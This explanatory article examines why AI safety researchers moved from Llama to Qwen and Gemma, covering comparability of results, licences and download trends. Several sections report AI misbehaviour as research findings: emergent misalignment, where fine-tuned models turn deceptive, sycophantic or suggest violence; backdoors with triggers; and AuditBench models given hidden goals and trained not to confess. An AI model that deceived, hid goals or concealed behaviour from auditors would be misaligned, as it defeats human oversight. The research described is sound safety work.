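If the team stays with Llama, it only needs to run method C, which gets 24% and beats both published figures. Qwen complied less often to begin with, and on Qwen method A gets 12% and method C gets 16%. If the team moves to Qwen and runs only method C, it will not have the 12% figure, and 16% will look far better than the 30% published for method A on Llama.

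Adjusting for the different starting points doesn't solve the problem. Method A removes 70% of Qwen's compliance and method C removes 60%, but the team can learn A's figure only by running A on Qwen. If it uses A's Llama figure of 50% instead, C looks better. A fair comparison on Qwen therefore takes four runs, and a comparison on both models takes five. With $m$ earlier methods, moving takes $m + 2$ runs and staying takes one. If every new figure needs three runs with different random seeds, the team in the example needs 12 runs to move and three to stay.

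A team that stays with Llama needs only one run if it uses exactly the same prompts, grader and scoring rules as the earlier papers. Otherwise, it also has to rerun the old methods on Llama.

### Emergent misalignment in different families

If a finding on Llama reliably held on Qwen, researchers could at least carry over their conclusions when they moved. Emergent misalignment, in which a model misbehaves broadly after fine-tuning on something narrow and harmful, is a good test because many groups have studied it on different models. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that GPT-4o, fine-tuned only on insecure code, gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. For example, it suggested violence as a way to make quick money.

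Other groups then produced the effect in several open model families, but they used different training data, settings and tests. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) compared eight open-weight models under one procedure. They fine-tuned each model on 13 datasets with the same LoRA settings and tested it on prompts from a pool of 3,202 that covered eight kinds of misbehaviour. They left out prompts on the same subject as the training data, because a model trained to give bad medical advice will give more of it.

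For each kind of misbehaviour, they compared the rate before fine-tuning, $r$, with the rate afterwards, $r'$:

$$\Delta = \frac{r' - r}{1 - r}$$

A rise from 20% to 60%, for instance, gives 0.5, because the model has moved halfway from 20% to the maximum of 100%. The table shows the average over all eight kinds of misbehaviour and separate scores for three of them.

| Model | Average | Deception | Sycophancy | Dangerous content |
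|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 14B | 0.565 | 0.641 | 0.438 | 0.643 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.306 | 0.446 | 0.127 | 0.275 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.236 | 0.408 | 0.223 | 0.172 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.220 | 0.587 | 0.116 | 0.083 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.217 | 0.583 | 0.005 | 0.105 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.197 | 0.334 | 0.173 | 0.088 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.079 | 0.425 | 0.011 | 0.032 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.001 | 0.005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

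Emergent misalignment clearly isn't peculiar to one family, since seven of the eight models shifted, but the size of the shift varies between models. A defence that brought Llama 3.3 70B down from 0.306 to 0.2 would be a real improvement, yet Qwen3 32B scores 0.197 with no defence. Models with similar averages can also misbehave in different ways. Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3 8B are close overall, but Gemma became more deceptive and Qwen more sycophantic.

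Changing generation within a family can matter as much as changing family. The average falls from 0.220 for Gemma 3 12B to 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B, a drop twice as large as the gap between Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3 8B. A group that moved to Qwen or Gemma in 2025 and then kept upgrading would have lost comparability again.

Some of these differences may come from the procedure. Domingues and colleagues trained each combination only once, so they can't say how much the results would vary between training runs. Ministral also lost 6.7 percentage points on ordinary ability tests, so part of its high score may reflect damage to the model. Identical settings also don't guarantee an equivalent intervention in models this different. Qwen3.8 27B has an unusual design in which only 16 of its 64 layers use full attention. LoRA changed the attention components in those 16 layers but not their counterparts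 in the other 48, which could explain why the training had almost no effect.

Domingues and colleagues also trained models on the insecure code that Betley's group had used on GPT-4o. Many studies measure emergent misalignment with eight questions from Betley's work, and on those questions these models gave misaligned answers at an average rate of 0.00. The broader tests did show a change, including a shift of 0.18 in discrimination. Someone who tried the original data and questions on these models could easily have concluded that the effect didn't exist in them.

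Results can depend on how answers are scored as well as on which questions are asked. Domingues and colleagues cite earlier work in which the measured rate changed substantially when researchers scored the same answers with a different judge model or cut-off. So even two papers on the same Llama model may not be comparable.

General patterns seem to carry over between models better than rates do. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) describes experiments that made Qwen2.5 14B misaligned in 12 ways and then fine-tuned it again on 12 kinds of well-behaved data. Most of the 144 combinations left little misalignment, even when the corrective data had no close connection to the harmful data. Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B showed the same overall pattern. In both, prompts that a judge model rated as more likely to draw out misbehaviour generally did so. A researcher with only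 the Llama results could have roughly predicted the Qwen results, but might have got the rates wrong.

### Steering in different families

Results on steering, which can change a model's output probabilities as well as its activations, carry over less well. In *Steering off Course*, Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested three steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, while the original studies had each used only a handful of models.

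One of the three, DoLa, aims to make a model more truthful. It assumes that factual knowledge enters in the later layers, so a token whose probability rises sharply towards the end is more likely to be correct. At each step, it finds the earlier layer whose predictions differ most from those of the final layer. It then scores each reasonably likely token $x$ by how much its probability has grown:

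$$\mathrm{score}(x) = \log \frac{q_{\mathrm{final}}(x)}{q_{\mathrm{early}}(x)}$$

Suppose the question is what the capital of Australia is, and the final layer gives Sydney 50% and Canberra 40%. An ordinary model would answer Sydney. If the earlier layer gave Sydney 40% and Canberra 10%, Canberra's probability has quadrupled while Sydney's has grown by a quarter, so DoLa chooses Canberra. (These figures are invented too.)

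The DoLa paper reported results only for the first generation of Llama. The table gives some of Da Silva and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and FACTOR, in which the model picks the correct continuation of a news text.

| Model | TruthfulQA without DoLa | With DoLa | FACTOR without DoLa | With DoLa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B | 26% | 32% | 58% | 63% |
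| Llama 2 7B | 29% | 29% | 72% | 73% |
| Llama 3 8B | 32% | 32% | 76% | 76% |
| Qwen 2 7B | 39% | 37% | 69% | 68% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 23% | 26% | 51% | 48% |

The benefit had almost disappeared by Llama 2. Da Silva and colleagues found that the probabilities of right and wrong answers tended to start rising at the same layer. When that happens, comparing the final layer with an earlier one reveals little about which answer is right. Staying within the Llama family would not have preserved the earlier result, because comparability requires the same weights.

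They also found a mistake in the original study's score calculations. On another TruthfulQA measure, the published score for Llama 1 with DoLa was 0.64, but the corrected score was 0.52, compared with 0.41 without DoLa. A researcher who stayed with Llama 1 and copied the published score to avoid rerunning DoLa would have compared a new method with an inflated score.

The other two methods, function vectors and task vectors, compress a few examples of a task, such as pairs of countries and capitals, into a vector. Inserting the vector into a model's activations should make the model do the task without seeing the examples. Da Silva and colleagues tried this on 11 tasks and counted how often a vector achieved at least 90% of the same model's accuracy with five examples in its prompt. Task vectors did so in 35% of the combinations of model and task. Function vectors did so in 20% with the original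 settings and 52% after a long search for better ones.

Because of that search, moving takes more work than one would expect from the number of runs. The researchers tried eight strengths and eight numbers of attention heads, and also searched for the best layer. On a model with 32 layers, that allows up to 2,048 settings for each task. A team that moved to Qwen and reran an old steering method with its Llama settings would probably make the method look worse than it is.

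Da Silva and colleagues found no difference in architecture that explained which models responded. Their tasks were also simple, such as translating words and forming the past tense, so the figures don't show how often steering for honesty or refusal carries over.

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), which is closer to safety research, tests vectors meant to make a model's written reasoning more faithful. On Gemma 3 12B, the effect was largest on MMLU, a broad knowledge test. On Qwen3.5 9B, steering worked consistently only on GPQA, a set of science questions, where vectors made from any of the datasets worked. On Gemma 3 4B, steering had almost no effect on GPQA. A researcher who had tested only one of these models with one dataset could have reached very different conclusions about the method depending on which they chose.

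Researchers can sometimes convert a steering vector from one model to another. *Require Frontier AI Labs To Release Small "Analog" Models* (Upadhyay, Bandi and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment on a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a trigger appears in the prompt. The experimenters made a vector that suppressed the backdoor in a 0.5B Qwen model, then trained a small network to translate Qwen's activations into those of a 3B Llama model. The translated vector cut the Llama model's response to the trigger from nearly 100% to under 5%, within two percentage points of the result from a vector made directly for Llama. The lead experimenter, Narmeen Oozeer, is also a co-author of this position paper, whose policy argument depends on such transfers working. Even if they do work, researchers have to run both models to train the translator, and the translator doesn't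 convert a published Llama score into a Qwen score.

Because effects vary so much between models, a researcher who tests a new method on Qwen learns little about whether it would have beaten an old one on Llama. This is a reason to stay with Llama, but it also means that a method that wins on Llama may lose on other models. The old results are therefore more useful for choosing between two methods for an experiment on Llama 3.3 70B than for learning how language models in general behave.

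### Researchers who stayed

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, February 2026), an alignment auditing benchmark released ten months after Llama 4, is one of the largest recent projects built on Llama. The researchers fine-tuned copies of Llama 3.3 70B to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering the user or quietly favouring Russia's geopolitical interests. They implanted each behaviour by training on either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They also used two kinds of training to stop the models from confessing, which made 56 models in all.

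An agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 then questioned each model and made ten guesses about what it was hiding. With ordinary chat alone, at least one guess was correct in 35.5% of investigations. The best additional tool, which used another model to write many openings for the target model to continue as plain text, raised this to 58.0%. Tools that read the target's activations did less well. SAEs gave little benefit overall, though in one case they helped the agent identify a model's bias against AI regulation in eight of 16 attempts instead of one.

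The paper's main text doesn't explain why the team chose Llama. Existing tools may have been part of the reason, since the team used SAEs that Goodfire, an interpretability company, had released for Llama 3.3 70B in January 2025. Sheshadri and colleagues also trained and released Qwen3 14B versions of their models, but their main results use only Llama. They warn that the tools may perform differently on other models.

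Repeating the full study on a second model would be a lot of work. The team compared 13 set-ups, including ordinary chat, and ran each one 16 times on every model, for a total of 11,648 investigations. Across all of them, the agent could write up to about 290 million tokens.

AuditBench also gives other researchers a new reason to use Llama. Anyone who invents an auditing tool can test it on the same 56 models and compare its results with the 13 already published. If the benchmark becomes popular, Llama 3.3 will stay in use for years after most people stop choosing it for new work.

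Llama is also still used for grading. Domingues and colleagues scored their eight models with two judges, Llama 3.1 70B and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini. Replacing a judge can change the measured rates, so later users of the benchmark will want to keep Llama as a judge even if they never study it.

A smaller sign of continued interest is that Llama 3.3 70B came first in the title of the November 2025 update on Neuronpedia's blog, *The Residual Stream*. The update shows that people were still adding tools for the model seven months after Llama 4, but not how many researchers used them.

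### Testing several families

Researchers can avoid much of the problem by testing several model families, including an old Llama model. They can then compare the new method with earlier results on Llama and use the other models to check whether the result is general. This may partly explain why Llama still appears in about two-fifths of the papers that use several model families.

Keeping Llama takes little extra effort in some experiments. *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) tested whether 21 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families would stop accepting true statements after a prompt presented invented statements as true. When the invented statements were about the locations of made-up cities, the median model rejected roughly half of the true statements it had previously accepted. With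 cities from fiction, such as Bikini Bottom, the median was 27%.

They also trained probes on the models' activations, labeling the invented statements as true. The probes' classifications changed far less often, for under 8% of statements in every subject. The whole project took about 70 hours on H200 GPUs, a little over three hours per model.

Dies and colleagues used 21 models, so they could report how common a pattern was across models, which they could not have learned from a single default model. For example, rare or obscure concepts were a recurring theme among the rejected statements in 15 models, while disputed or ambiguous political geography was a theme in only six.

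Experiments that involve training, or thousands of conversations with each model, are harder to repeat across several model families. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) leaves replication on a larger range of models to future work. A small group with a tight budget may do best to run the full experiment on a newer model and repeat only the main result on Llama.

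### The age of the older Llamas

Using the same model makes results easier to compare, but the model becomes less representative of current AI every year. In the emergent misalignment study, the two newest models, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.8 27B, shifted least. If newer models are more resistant, experiments on Llama 3.3 would overstate the problem. The evidence is weak because the Qwen result may be an artefact, and Domingues and colleagues say the trend doesn't hold across all eight models.

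Llama 3.3 was only 14 months old when AuditBench appeared, and scientists in general use much older models. *Science Is Falling Behind the Frontier* (Trišović, Fogelson et al., 2025) examined 522,248 papers that cite foundation models, which are large pretrained models that people adapt to many tasks. It separated papers that used a model from those that only mentioned it. In every field, the models used were typically at least three years old when the paper came out. The average age was 3.3 years in linguistics and 6.0 in physics.

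That comparison makes Llama look better than it should. Image models account for 62% of the uses in the study, and an old one may still be perfectly good for a biologist who wants to count cells. But safety researchers usually want to learn about AI systems themselves, so the age of the model affects what their results mean.

Trišović and colleagues also found that the models scientists use have fallen behind new models in size. In 2015, the average model in use was 5.4 times larger than the average new one. By 2024, the average new model was 6.9 times larger than the average one in use. They suggest cost and technical difficulty as likely reasons. A researcher who moves from Llama 3.1 8B to Qwen3 8B gets a newer model, but one just as far below the largest systems in size.

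Upadhyay and colleagues want governments to address that gap by requiring AI companies to release a small "analog" of each frontier model, with the same training data, a similar design, and 0.5% to 5% of the parameters. They estimate that an 8B analog would cost $92,759 to produce and host, before staff costs. They admit that some behaviour may appear only in the largest models, and that research on transferring safety methods from small models to large ones is at an early stage.

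They use Llama as their main example of the benefits. According to their paper, more than 60 peer-reviewed studies have used Llama-derived models to develop safety or interpretability tools, and several of these tools later transferred to closed frontier models. They don't list the studies or explain how they counted them. The number is believable, and may even be low, since *A Survey on Agentic Security* found 102 papers that evaluate a Llama model in its field alone, though some of those may not be peer-reviewed. The claim about transfer is harder to check without knowing which tools they mean.

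Their other figures, roughly 15,800 citations of the first Llama paper and 7.7 million downloads of the most popular version, measure popularity, not a benefit to safety. They also write that Meta reports no measurable loss of revenue from selling access to its models, but give no source. Even if that is true, Meta's experience is a poor guide for companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic that depend on selling access, because Meta earns most of its money from advertising.

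The proposal would still have covered the sizes that Llama 4 lacked. Under its limits, an analog of the 400B Maverick would have had between 2B and 20B parameters.

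## Whether safety researchers had their own reasons or followed the wider field

People throughout machine learning moved from Llama to Qwen between late 2024 and 2026, and safety researchers may simply have followed them. That would explain much of their use of Qwen, but it explains their use of Gemma less well, because Gemma use grew little outside interpretability.

Following the field can be sensible. When most people fine-tune Qwen, programmers test training libraries on it first, and reviewers expect to see it in papers. Safety researchers also have a principled reason to study Qwen, since a weakness they find in it affects more of the models people are building.

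### Downloads and derivative models

*The ATOM Report* has the most detailed dates for the wider move. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects and Florian Brand tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main site for distributing open weights. They counted downloads and derivatives, which are models made by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting an existing one. They left out copies only converted to run on a home computer, and derivatives with five or fewer downloads.

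By their count, total downloads of Chinese models passed those of American models in late July 2025, and Qwen alone passed Llama that September, with 325.4 million downloads to Llama's 323.7 million. By March 2026, Qwen had gained about 617 million more, for a total of 942.1 million, while Llama had gained about 152 million, for a total of 476.0 million.

These dates lag the actual change because the totals are cumulative. Qwen started behind, so people must have been downloading it faster than Llama for some time before September. The derivative figures are monthly and show an earlier shift. Meta's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024 and later fell to 11%, while Qwen's rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69% in February 2026. Lambert and Brand date Qwen's rise to the release of Qwen2.5 in September 2024. They also say Qwen became the leading base for derivatives as early as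 June 2024, but they attribute that month's spike mostly to spam, so September 2024 is the safer date.

From May 2025, Llama and Gemma each made up about 10% of new derivatives. So most of Llama's fall from 44% seems to have happened between August 2024 and spring 2025, largely before anyone could have reacted to Llama 4.

On OpenRouter, a service that passes prompts to hosted models, Meta's share of the text that open models processed also peaked early, at 37.4% in January 2025, and reached zero by August. The data cover only the ten most used open models each month, so zero means no Llama model was among them.

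None of these figures measures research directly. Hugging Face counts every request for a model's files as a download, so automated software tests inflate the totals for small models. A university that keeps one shared copy of Llama 3.1 8B on its cluster might add a single download in two years. Older Llama models were also downloaded heavily in the sizes that academics use. As of May 2026, the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B had 152.4 million lifetime downloads, the most of any model from 7B to 9B, compared with 133.8 million for Qwen2.5 7B. Interconnects found at the start of 2026 that Llama was still by far the most downloaded Western family, although Meta no longer updated it.

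### Where Qwen's users work

Much of the growth in scientists' use of open-weight models came from authors with links to China. Dunivin identified the country of the first or last author's institution for 48,129 papers that used a single model family. In 28.9% of these papers, the first or last author worked at a Chinese institution. In another 11.5%, neither did, but a program classified at least one of their names as Chinese. The other 59.6% had no observed link to China.

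Between 2023 and the first half of 2026, the share of these papers that used an open-weight model rose from 12.8% to 35.8%. Papers linked to China make up 38.9% of the sample but account for 13.9 percentage points of that growth, or 60.2%. Of those 13.9 points, 3.7 came from papers by authors with Chinese names at institutions outside China. Some of those authors presumably work in American or European laboratories, so the 60.2% includes more than research done in China.

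Dunivin also estimated how likely each group was to choose each kind of model, adjusting for publication date and research field. The table shows the estimates for 2026; closed models make up the remainder.

| Authors | Chinese open-weight model | Other open-weight model | Closed model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At a Chinese institution | 37.1% | 15.0% | 47.9% |
| No observed link to China | 9.2% | 18.5% | 72.3% |

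Among authors with no link to China, the estimated share using a Chinese open-weight model had grown about thirtyfold from 0.3% in 2023. These authors were still twice as likely to choose another open-weight model, such as Llama, Gemma or Mistral, as a Chinese one. Safety researchers who need weights can't choose a closed model, so the first two columns matter most for them. Chinese models made up about a third of the open-weight choices by authors with no link to China and about 71% of those by authors at Chinese institutions.

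Qwen's overall share could therefore rise a lot even if safety groups in London or Berkeley kept using Llama. Chinese institutions produced 24.8% of the papers in the 2026 sample but, at the estimated rates, would account for more than half of the use of Chinese open-weight models. In every 100 papers, about nine using these models would come from Chinese institutions and about eight from elsewhere.

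The 2026 estimates are shaky because Dunivin could find a country for only 39.5% of that year's papers that used only Qwen models. Open-weight models were also used in 44.0% of all single-family papers that year, compared with 35.8% of those in the sample, so they must be more common in the papers without a known country. Nobody knows how many of those papers come from China. Safety researchers outside China may also have adopted Qwen faster than other groups, such as doctors, did.

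The figures also don't show why the groups differ. Dunivin writes that the study can't identify researchers' motives or separate the effects of performance, price, language, access and institutional support. Chinese researchers might choose Qwen because it handles Chinese well, because their colleagues use it, or because American services are hard for them to reach.

Some Western organisations also had reasons to avoid Chinese models. *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models* (Willison, 2025) quotes Lambert's view that people greatly underestimate how many companies can't use Qwen or DeepSeek because they come from China. Alibaba doesn't publish Qwen's training data, so outsiders can't rule out that the model would put hidden weaknesses into code it writes. University groups probably face fewer restrictions on using Chinese models than safety teams inside companies do.

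### What the licences allow a university to do

Most of the conditions in Llama 4's licence matter little to a university, although Interconnects called the licence "onerous" when the model came out. The full text, included on Meta's download page for Scout, *Llama-4-Scout-17B-16E*, lets people use, copy and modify the model free of charge. Before downloading it, they have to give their legal name, date of birth and organisation. A group that publishes a fine-tuned version must include the licence, display the words "Built with Llama" and begin the new model's name with "Llama", but the naming rule doesn't affect a group that publishes only a paper.

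The naming rule also covers models trained on Llama's output. According to Meta's *Troubleshooting & FAQ*, a developer who trains a new model on text written by Llama 3.1 405B must put "Llama" at the start of the new model's name. A safety group that used Llama to write training conversations for a Qwen model would therefore have to publish it under a name starting with "Llama", which is awkward but hardly a reason to give up a project. Meta also doesn't seem to have applied the rule strictly. DeepSeek's DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B has "Llama" near the end of its name, and people have downloaded it 4.6 million times.

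The rule was also in place well before the move. *Llama 3 versus LLama 3.1 License Terms* (Mitchell, 2024) shows it in the licence for Llama 3.1, which came out in July 2024. That licence was more useful to researchers than the Llama 2 and Llama 3 licences, which had completely banned training other models on Llama's output. Llama's share of new derivatives peaked the month after Meta relaxed this ban, so the licence is a poor explanation for the later decline.

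Llama 4 created a serious obstacle for researchers in the European Union. Meta's *Llama 4 Acceptable Use Policy* withholds the right to use its multimodal models, which accept images as well as text and include Scout and Maverick, from individuals domiciled in the EU and companies based there. The wording covers the models themselves, not just their vision capabilities as Interconnects described it, and a notice in Microsoft's *Llama 4 Scout 17B 16E Instruct* applies the restriction to the whole of Scout. A university might argue that it isn't a company, but the restriction would still apply to individual researchers domiciled in the EU.

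Meta lets EU residents use the restricted models when working for a company based elsewhere, and it considers requests from researchers case by case. Europeans could also stay with the older text models. The policy for Llama 3.3 has the same clause, but when ptrdvn asked on Hugging Face whether it covered the 70B model (*Is EU use permitted with THIS model?*), Meta replied that the model was text-only. The clause was therefore a reason not to adopt Llama 4 in Europe, but not a reason to stop using Llama.

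Alibaba's terms were simpler for most of its models. According to *More, Better Open Source Options*, many Qwen2.5 models have the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets people use, change and republish a model for any purpose if they keep the notices and mark their changes. The 3B and 72B models instead require special arrangements for commercial use. The 3B model's download page (Qwen, 2024) lists a separate research licence. One of Alibaba's custom licences, in the catalogue ScanCode LicenseDB, has a branding rule similar to Meta's. People who publish a model trained on Qwen's output must display "Built with Qwen" or "Improved using Qwen", though they can name the model as they like.

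DeepSeek's terms were looser still. In April 2025, Interconnects noted that DeepSeek's latest flagship model had an MIT licence, which does not restrict what people build from it. But the Llama distillations of R1 are derived from Meta's models, so Meta's conditions still apply to them.

Researchers' choices suggest that licences mattered little. Gandhi and colleagues compared Qwen and Llama on the Countdown puzzle using Qwen2.5 3B, one of the few models in that series without an Apache licence. Lambert, as quoted by Willison, grouped Gemma with Llama as having a "very restrictive" licence, but interpretability researchers adopted Gemma anyway. Licences may matter more to people who want to build products, and Alibaba has since tightened its terms for them. eWeek's *Alibaba Releases Qwen3.8-27B Under Apache 2.0 as Max Model Adds Licensing Limits* reports that some businesses with revenue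 above $50 million need a separate licence for the largest Qwen3.8 model. The 27B model, a more practical size for a university, is still under Apache 2.0.

### What each explanation predicts

Some possible reasons for the move are faults in Llama, and others are attractions elsewhere. The two kinds of reason would have led researchers to start moving at different times and in different kinds of project.

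| Explanation | When the move should begin | Which projects should move |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 had no small dense model | After 5 April 2025 | New projects of every kind in groups with few GPUs |
| Meta restricted Llama 4 in the EU | After 5 April 2025 | New projects in the EU |
| Gemma had interpretability tools | From the second half of 2024 | Work on SAEs and circuits, to Gemma |
| Qwen and the R1 distillations could reason | From January 2025 | Work on chains of thought and reinforcement learning, mostly to Qwen |
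| Safety researchers followed the field | Gradually from autumn 2024 | All kinds of project, mostly to Qwen |

Researchers who test a new method against published Llama results need their results to be comparable, so they are likely to be the last to leave Llama, whatever the others' reasons for leaving.

A publication date can rule out a reaction to Llama 4 but, because of the delay before publication, can't prove one.

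### Choices before and after Llama 4

Several researchers chose Gemma or Qwen too early to be reacting to Llama 4. AxBench and SAEBench used Gemma 2, in February 2025 Nanda recommended studying the 1.5B Qwen distillation, and in March Gandhi and colleagues made their comparison. These choices fit the explanations based on Gemma's tools and on small reasoning models.

Betley's group also used a Qwen model, alongside GPT-4o, in its February 2025 paper on emergent misalignment. The model was a 32B version of Qwen2.5 specialised for programming, which suited an experiment on insecure code. Qwen offered a coding model at a size that Llama 3 lacked, which would have attracted researchers in any field. The choice had nothing to do with SAEs or chains of thought, and it can't have been a reaction to Llama 4, which had not yet been released.

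The clearest sign that Llama 4 pushed researchers away is Nanda's remark that he had heard bad things about it, though he recommended Qwen3 mostly for its own merits. The later papers don't show researchers abandoning Llama in general. *Thought Anchors* used mainly a Qwen distillation, but AuditBench, which doesn't study small reasoning models, relied on Llama 3.3 70B as late as February 2026. If Llama 4 had driven people away, a modest project like *LSSF* should have moved to a newer small model, but its main experiments still used two models from 2024, one of them Llama 3.1 8B.

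If safety researchers took up Qwen faster that summer, the timing alone couldn't show whether they were disappointed with Llama 4 or drawn to Qwen3, because both models came out in the same month. Comparing the kinds of projects that adopted Qwen might help distinguish the two explanations. Llama 4's size should have affected researchers studying refusals on one GPU as much as those studying chains of thought, whereas Qwen3's thinking mode should have attracted mainly those studying chains of thought.

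Llama 4 can't have started the decline, but it may have stopped people from coming back, since a good 8B version might have kept some users and won back others.

The use of Gemma is the best evidence that some safety researchers had their own reasons. Many people working on SAEs chose Gemma 2, although following the field would have led them to Llama in late 2024, when it had its largest lead in derivatives, and would have led those starting in 2025 to Qwen. Lambert and Brand found that neither Gemma 2 nor Gemma 3 did much for Google's position among open models, so general popularity is an unlikely reason for the choice, and Google's tools are a much more likely one.

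The choice of Qwen for research on reasoning is harder to classify. Safety researchers wanted small models that wrote out their reasoning, as did many people who only wanted better scores in mathematics, so both groups had good reason to pick the same models in the same months. A safety researcher who chose a Qwen distillation to study faithfulness had a reason specific to safety, but an outside observer could not have distinguished that choice from following the wider field.

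These examples also aren't a random sample of safety research. Benchmarks and widely read lists of advice are easy to find, while most papers come from small groups whose choice of model nobody has examined. The examples show that some researchers left Llama before Llama 4 and others stayed after it, but not how common either was.

### Evidence that would settle the question

A monthly count of safety papers by exact model version would answer much of this question. It would need to separate Llama 3.1 8B from Llama 4 Scout, and work on reasoning from work on refusals or steering, and to include other machine-learning papers from the same months for comparison. If Llama's use fell at the same rate in safety papers as in the others, across every kind of project, the simplest explanation would be that safety researchers followed the field. If the drop came mainly after April 2025, among groups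 with few GPUs and in projects unrelated to reasoning, Llama 4's size would be the more likely explanation.

Much of the data for such a count already exists. Dunivin has published all 3,619,386 possible model mentions that the search found, with identifiers for the papers they came from, and someone with a good list of alignment and interpretability papers could match it to these records. But many papers name only the model family, and it would still be hard to tell from the publication date when the researchers chose the model. The code released with many papers could help with both problems, because its version history often records which model a group loaded and when that model's name first appeared.

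A survey could ask authors directly about their motives. The most useful questions would be when they chose their model, what else they considered, and whether they would have used an 8B Llama 4 if Meta had released one. Authors may misremember, or give a technical reason for a choice their laboratory made out of habit, so their answers would be more convincing if the dates they gave matched those in their code.
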